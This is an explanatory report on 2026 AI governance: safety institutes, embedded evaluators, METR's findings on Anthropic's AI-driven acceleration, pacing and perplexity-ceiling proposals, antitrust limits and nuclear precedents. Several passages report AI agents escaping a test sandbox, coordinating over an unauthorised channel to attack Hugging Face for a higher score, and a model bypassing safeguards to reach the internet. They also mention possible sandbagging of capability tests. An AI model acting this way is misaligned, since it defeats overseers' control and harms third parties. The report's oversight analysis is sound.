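A government institute ought to be able to settle such disagreements, because it doesn't need to sell anything. In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveys developers, that it had also given the American and British institutes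 early versions of its o3 model.

Governments then changed the institutes' purposes. When the British institute changed its name in February 2025, ministers told it to concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That October its new interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. He presumably knows a lot about hostile states, but he comes from an agency that keeps most of its work secret.

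The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. It still tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but the Commerce Department also asked it to assess rival countries' AI and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That gives CAISI a reason to be tactful about American models in public. That autumn it published a detailed evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and judged DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation may be correct, but it also reached the conclusion the administration wanted.

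Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, and a developer may offer less access after officials publish a damaging result. The British institute said in 2024 that it would publish only a selection of its results and leave out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. If it publishes nothing about a model, the public therefore can't conclude that it found no problems.

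The American institute, CAISI, also has a weak legal basis. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* listed formal authorisation for CAISI among the demands safety advocates should make of Congress. Without that authorisation, a new commerce secretary could change the institute's remit again.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Reuters reported that in negotiations over the details, both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA published the Reuters report as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR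 employee-level access in AI safety push*.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, can be compared with METR's terms at Anthropic and with two less ambitious arrangements from earlier in the year.

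| | What the evaluators see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| **METR tests OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June)** | The finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal teams must approve the published summary |
| **METR reviews Anthropic's pace of development (August to October)** | Internal training data, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews | Anthropic can redact anything that isn't public |
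| **METR's team inside Anthropic (from October)** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public, but it has no veto |
| **Apollo's team inside OpenAI (from November)** | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and conversations with staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

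The terms for publishing outside reviews improved quickly. In June METR (2026) had to warn readers that OpenAI's press and legal staff had approved its text. By October METR could publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without asking permission. Anthropic gives this freedom only to some outside reviewers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, has a narrower task and needs permission to publish.

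Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an employee said that managers had ignored an alarming test. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes the evaluators depend on the company to confirm facts it might want to hide. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators' access as a whole falls short of what Altman promised, though he approves of the organisations OpenAI chose.

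Developers choose their evaluators in all of these arrangements, which is a weakness, though they don't always pay them. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an embedded evaluator, while nonprofits would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. Some evaluators have signed an open letter saying that nobody with significant other business with a developer should be its embedded evaluator. They are partly arguing against a competitor, but they are right that Accenture would have more to lose from angering Anthropic than its evaluation fee.

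Six people is also very few. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. A METR employee with access to every internal report still needs time to read them. Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

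### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's development speed is the best available example of what researchers can produce with deep access. It is separate from the embedded team's work and began before that team arrived. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the company's research. If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for.

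They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

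The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index has problems too. It concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

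Access changed METR's result. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which no university could have done. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

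Other researchers can't properly check METR's work. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say when they depended on missing material. METR admits in its summary that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were cut because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The safety reason is serious, since a researcher who fears rapid acceleration shouldn't want to publish instructions for it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's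 lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. One solution is to show the full report to people who don't build AI. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena it.

The report came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and it embarrassed a chief executive who had just called for a slowdown. This is some evidence of METR's independence, but investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. METR's earlier criticism is more convincing evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access after that.

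### Closer access and the danger of capture

An evaluator can be captured without lying. If they need to be invited back, they may choose milder words or let a doubtful redaction pass. METR is unusually honest about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It let companies withdraw silently before they had approved any disclosures, and it challenged relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

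Leaving out a claim you can't defend is usually good practice, but a critic with no relationship to protect might have worked harder to find out whether it was true. Letting companies withdraw silently is a bigger flaw, because one with something to hide could have left the study without readers knowing it had taken part.

Secrecy also limits how much evaluators can criticise each other's work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but it also prevents other colleagues from seeing the work and pointing out mistakes.

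There is a reasonable case for having company staff do the assessing instead of outsiders. Aviation regulators, for example, delegate some aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees because those employees know the aircraft best. METR's experience partly supports this view. Its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the 11 weeks as it received more detailed information. It depended heavily on two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the company's best-informed people on the subject. Anthropic also recognized the acceleration first. It had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in September, whereas METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

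They weren't equally open about it, though, since the same company had published a risk report that understated the acceleration. Private interviews can combine insiders' knowledge with outsiders' freedom to publish, and METR has proposed that every developer allow them. They work best when employees can speak without their managers finding out and evaluators can use what they learn. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's confirmation rule makes this harder for Apollo.

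METR's embedded team has good access, takes no money from Anthropic and has considerable freedom to publish and warn. It can also choose many of its own questions. But it can do this work only with Anthropic's permission, because the company invited it in and no law requires the company to let it stay.

Amodei has asked for such a law. According to the Associated Press report on WPXI, his 30 November essay called for compulsory embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and repeated his call for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. A developer could then no longer end an evaluation by withdrawing its invitation. But an agency that licenses evaluators can also drop them, and unless the law limited the grounds for doing so, evaluators would have to worry about offending the government instead of Anthropic.

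## Can developers agree to slow down?

Embedded evaluators can report how fast a company is moving, but they can't slow it down. In the second half of 2026, researchers and then the heads of several leading developers said AI was advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up. Most of their proposals would work only if other companies or a government joined in.

### From a break-in to a presidential refusal

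In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites METR's figures of about 1,200 agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and about 700 taking part in the attack. They were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI researchers were among those who had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers had to coordinate to survive it.

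In September, Dario Amodei took up the petition's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

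Amodei also explained why he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He now thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used that time well.

OpenAI paused again that month. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Exame cites, OpenAI also dropped the release of a successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, after the successor did worse in safety tests.

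Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's plan, but President Trump did not. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

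This put companies and researchers at odds with the US and Chinese governments. The US government didn't want to lose the race, and the Chinese government suspected that the slowdown was an American attempt to get ahead.

Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026) that the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI. The White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed it. A hotline might stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't slow either country's developers.

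### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become until they can monitor them better. He wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

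log perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*.

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model always choosing between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10 (HeadTopics, *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, 2026). A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI published scores for its own models, measured on a fixed sample of its internal code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell:

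| Log perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.69 would correspond to 2.0 tokens. Small changes in the score have therefore come with very large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki says the company could not have predicted those changes in ability.

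Under his plan, developers would agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. After that, they would set another limit. He hasn't proposed a number or a date for the first limit, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he didn't say who would verify compliance.

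Perplexity has an obvious weakness as a limit because it misses most of what developers add after pretraining. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki admitting that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A ceiling near GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

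Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because companies use different data and divide text into different tokens. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that a Microsoft model scored 0.819 on the same test data as OpenAI's, so comparison is possible if companies share a test. But a shared test could be easy to cheat on. A developer that wanted to stay under a ceiling might make its model look worse than it is by leaving out training data that resembles the test.

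Even so, perplexity may be a better basis for a limit than computing power. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on perplexity would restrict at least some of those gains, which a cap on computing power would miss.

### Anthropic's delay and the law Amodei wants

Eight days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed five principles for a federal law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail. They would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier:

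- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using one internally, as well as before release. It would publish serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Audits would join the compulsory tests that Amodei had already asked for. If the risk was unacceptable, officials could block internal use and training as well as release, under a clear procedure.
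- **Embedded evaluators.** Every company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After a large jump in capability, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make its successors more capable. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without safeguards to match.

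Anthropic itself is trying a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research.

How much the wait slows development depends heavily on its length. Suppose a developer finishes a stronger model every 90 days and uses each one to help build the next. With a 14-day wait, the new model can help for 76 of those days. With a 60-day wait, it can help for only 30. With a 90-day wait, it can't help at all, so the developer has to build each model with the one before last. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, but in this example only a longer wait would slow development very much.

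Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January.

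Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an OpenAI statement of their own, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model.

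Altman and Brockman's statement supports Pachocki's measure but doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is measuring how much smarter than a person a model is. Perplexity can show only that one model predicts text better than another. Altman and Brockman also ask for shared standards without saying whether a law should enforce them, whereas Amodei wants a law.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The proposals do quite differently on that test:

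| | What triggers it | What lifts it | Who adjudicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's training delay** | Anthropic's view that its security and alignment need work | Anthropic's satisfaction, in January at the earliest | Anthropic |
| **OpenAI's ceiling** | An agreed score that nobody has set | Better monitoring, not yet defined | Not specified |
| **Amodei's speed limit** | A large jump in capability | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | A government agency |

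### What six weeks costs

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his reasoning that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about 12% of a 12-month lead, 17% of the eight-month lead Mallaby estimates, and 23% of a 6-month lead. It would be 46% of a three-month lead over an American rival.

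Anthropic has probably lost less than six weeks, because it has continued its smaller-scale research. Amodei says this will make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the race models, a lead allows a developer to be careful, so using up to a quarter of it on precautions is roughly what a cautious leader should do. But four delays like this one would take 24 weeks, almost all of a six-month lead, unless the Chinese developers slowed down too.

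Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, though this may not show that the market rewards caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, says that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The post puts the morning's rise at only about 7%.

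The prospectus had also already disclosed the delay and, as Tech Trenches points out, put it at more than a month, so part of the news was old. Amodei's essay also contained good news for Anthropic's business, that Claude had helped the company replace outside software with its own. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day as that passage drew attention. The delay could have lowered Anthropic's share price while something else raised it by more.

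### Why one company's restraint can fail

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what to do. Felstead also recalls the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every developer to stop training the most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer stopped, and none could be confident that the others would.

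Google's behaviour in the autumn shows that a developer's public support for pacing can mean little. Hassabis backed Amodei's plan in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. On 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

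Google didn't break an agreement, because there wasn't one. It had presumably trained those models before it could react to Anthropic's delay. Anthropic also kept selling, and released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Pacing as Amodei defines it allows this, but a rival that sees these releases has little reason to hold back its own.

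Amodei has a more hopeful theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and some people take jobs there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Events since September support him in part. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators, and Microsoft published a perplexity score after OpenAI did. Revealing this information has drawbacks for a company but doesn't stop it from building its next model. Nobody had matched the six-week delay by the start of December. OpenAI did pause on its own in September, and Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They also say they often make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards.

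### What competitors may lawfully agree

An agreement between developers to slow down together might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or sell a product.

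The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, it runs little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
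- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still reduce another's output, though.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could condemn it automatically.

Anthropic's delay is fairly safe legally because the company acted alone. Pachocki's plan for limits that developers are "committed to not crossing" is riskier. The commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

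Safety may not be a defence either. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and new guidance could reduce the uncertainty.

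A statute would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring. This is a strong practical argument for Amodei's approach over a private agreement. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it probably gives companies less protection.

The forecasting group AI Futures thinks the American government could already require companies to pace development, with almost no preparation. A commenter on its blog replies that no existing law allows this. The government has stopped models before. Mowshowitz describes in *AI #173* how the White House used export controls in June to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could get around Fable's safeguards by asking it to fix code. But while export controls can stop a company from supplying a model, they may not allow the government to slow the company's internal research.

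### How anyone would notice cheating

Writing about Anthropic's delay, Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule or will see training begin. This is largely true of the public. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. But the public can't check how long the delay lasts or whether the company had other reasons for it.

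Embedded evaluators with access to training records could see when a large run starts, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. Compliance with the 14-day wait would be harder for them to judge, because a researcher who uses a new model to find out why training fails may be making the next model safer, more capable or both. Anthropic currently decides how to classify such research.

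Compliance with a perplexity limit might be easier to check if an evaluator could run a secret test on the model right after pretraining. Outsiders could run the same test on a Chinese model once its developer published suitable weights. But they would learn nothing about a model that a company in either country kept private, and any cheating would be months old by the time the model was released. Any agreement with China therefore needs some form of inspection, which a hotline doesn't provide.

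### The charge that incumbents want protection

Critics have accused Amodei of asking for rules that his company can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that leading developers with large legal teams would write the rules and then shut newcomers out. He also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who could switch it off.

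The usual reply to the first objection is to exempt small companies, as California's revenue threshold does. An essay in Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them higher costs. Amodei's principles would apply only at or near the frontier, so most startups would have no waiting period. But a company that caught up with the leaders would face all the rules just as it began to threaten their position.

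Two of Amodei's other positions make it less likely that his main motive is to protect Anthropic from competition. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed every regulation. An incumbent seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. A speed limit on self-improvement would also restrict Anthropic in the area where METR found it accelerating. The company could still have a commercial motive, because the leading developer may find it easier to stay ahead if everyone at the frontier has to wait.

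Le Pogam's objection about officials is harder to answer. The administration that blacklisted Anthropic over two contract terms and shut down two of its models in June could have used a power to block training in the same way. Amodei asks for a clear procedure, but that would help only if courts enforced it.

### The charge that the steps are too small

Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports most of the five principles but doubts they would constrain developers much. A company could write a risk assessment that meets the law but gives officials little information. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and kept a different one as its real policy. The major developers already test their models before release, so a law that only requires tests would change little. He also thinks America's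 lead over China is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei suggests.

Tech Trenches compares the new six-week delay with Anthropic's earlier conduct. Amodei has said that the company held back Mythos for about four months, from February to June, and probably gave up a significant part of its lead.

Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might get ahead and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may grow longer, and the training delay could also continue. A modest step that a company takes is more valuable than a long pause it promises only if everyone else joins.

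Anthropic had said by June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei calling a pause undesirable, unless he means only a pause without China. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support a pause that included everybody.

The six-week delay also looks short compared with what Amodei thinks is needed. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and it would take almost nine such delays to gain one year.

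## How did nuclear power divide authority between state, scientists and industry?

In 1939, a few physicists tried to persuade their rivals to withhold dangerous research. They failed at first but succeeded a year later, then lost control of the field to the American government. Companies entered the field in the 1950s, but they built their best-known safety system only after an accident in 1979 frightened them.

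### Why the physicists' secrecy failed in 1939

*Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on letters and interviews, traces the idea to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. Szilard realised in the early 1930s that if one nuclear reaction set off two more, the resulting chain could release enormous energy. In 1935 he suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and disliked the idea of secrecy.

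In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard about the discovery of fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this unlikely. He said "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had told Joliot nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a much vaguer letter, in which Szilard said secrecy might become necessary and he would cable if anyone agreed on it. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

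On 31 March, Szilard's group formally proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Several American physicists and two leading British ones agreed. Even Fermi held back a paper, because he thought the majority should decide.

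Joliot and his colleagues refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and if a rival published first, they might struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. A mistaken American news release had also suggested that the most important result was already public. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the plan, and Weart thinks Joliot's team might have taken it more seriously if Fermi had written to them.

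Their next paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

### Why it held in 1940

The American government still had little interest in censorship. In April 1940 an admiral suggested to Szilard that the physicists could censor themselves.

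Some physicists had begun to withhold results, one paper at a time. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague made the same request. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly and turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

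That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without realising its connection to fission. Other scientists protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a general system for withholding sensitive papers. Breit, who had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee released the harmless papers and showed the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. He told the editors he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

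Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed in 1939, although both offered authors similar credit. Breit had an official position and needed only a few editors to cooperate, while Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory. The war had also removed much of the competition, since scientists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission after September 1939. An American who withheld results in 1940 no longer risked losing the credit to scientists in Paris. And as the German army defeated France, even people who disliked secrecy were ready to accept it.

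The silence gave something away, though. Soviet physicists noticed that leading Americans had disappeared from the journals, and guessed why.

### A state monopoly, and ideas born secret

After the Second World War, scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy. They won civilian control, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilians.

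Congress gave the government ownership of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of the plants that produced it. Companies could work as contractors but could not own a reactor. Scientists did not regain the freedom to publish. Congress created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power. Officials normally have to decide that a document is secret, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government, and it stays secret unless officials release it.

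In 1940 physicists decided for themselves what was too dangerous to publish, but after 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made that decision and controlled the security clearances that scientists needed to see each other's work.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, was the most famous scientist to lose his clearance. In 1949 he chaired an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) advisory committee that opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended his clearance in December 1953. After a hearing the next spring, a review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC's commissioners also voted against restoring it, by four to one.

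The commissioners based their decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his advice. They had some grounds, since he admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war. But scientists who followed the hearing could see that their own unwelcome advice might be used against them years later. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

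The government also tried to apply the secrecy law to private citizens. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, worked out the main principle of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified sources. The government argued that his article nevertheless contained restricted data, and in March a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing it. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

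Both cases are evidence that a state can gain predictability by making research less independent. The law may have slowed the spread of some weapons designs, but it could not stop a determined amateur from working out the general idea.

### Letting companies in

Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors in 1954. Companies could own reactors with a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and could see some of the information needed to build them. But few wanted to risk a lawsuit that could destroy the company. A 1957 study for the AEC estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover per reactor.

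The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 filled part of the gap. The government added $500 million of cover, and Congress capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. That was 8% of the worst-case property damage in the AEC's study. Victims or taxpayers would have borne the rest.

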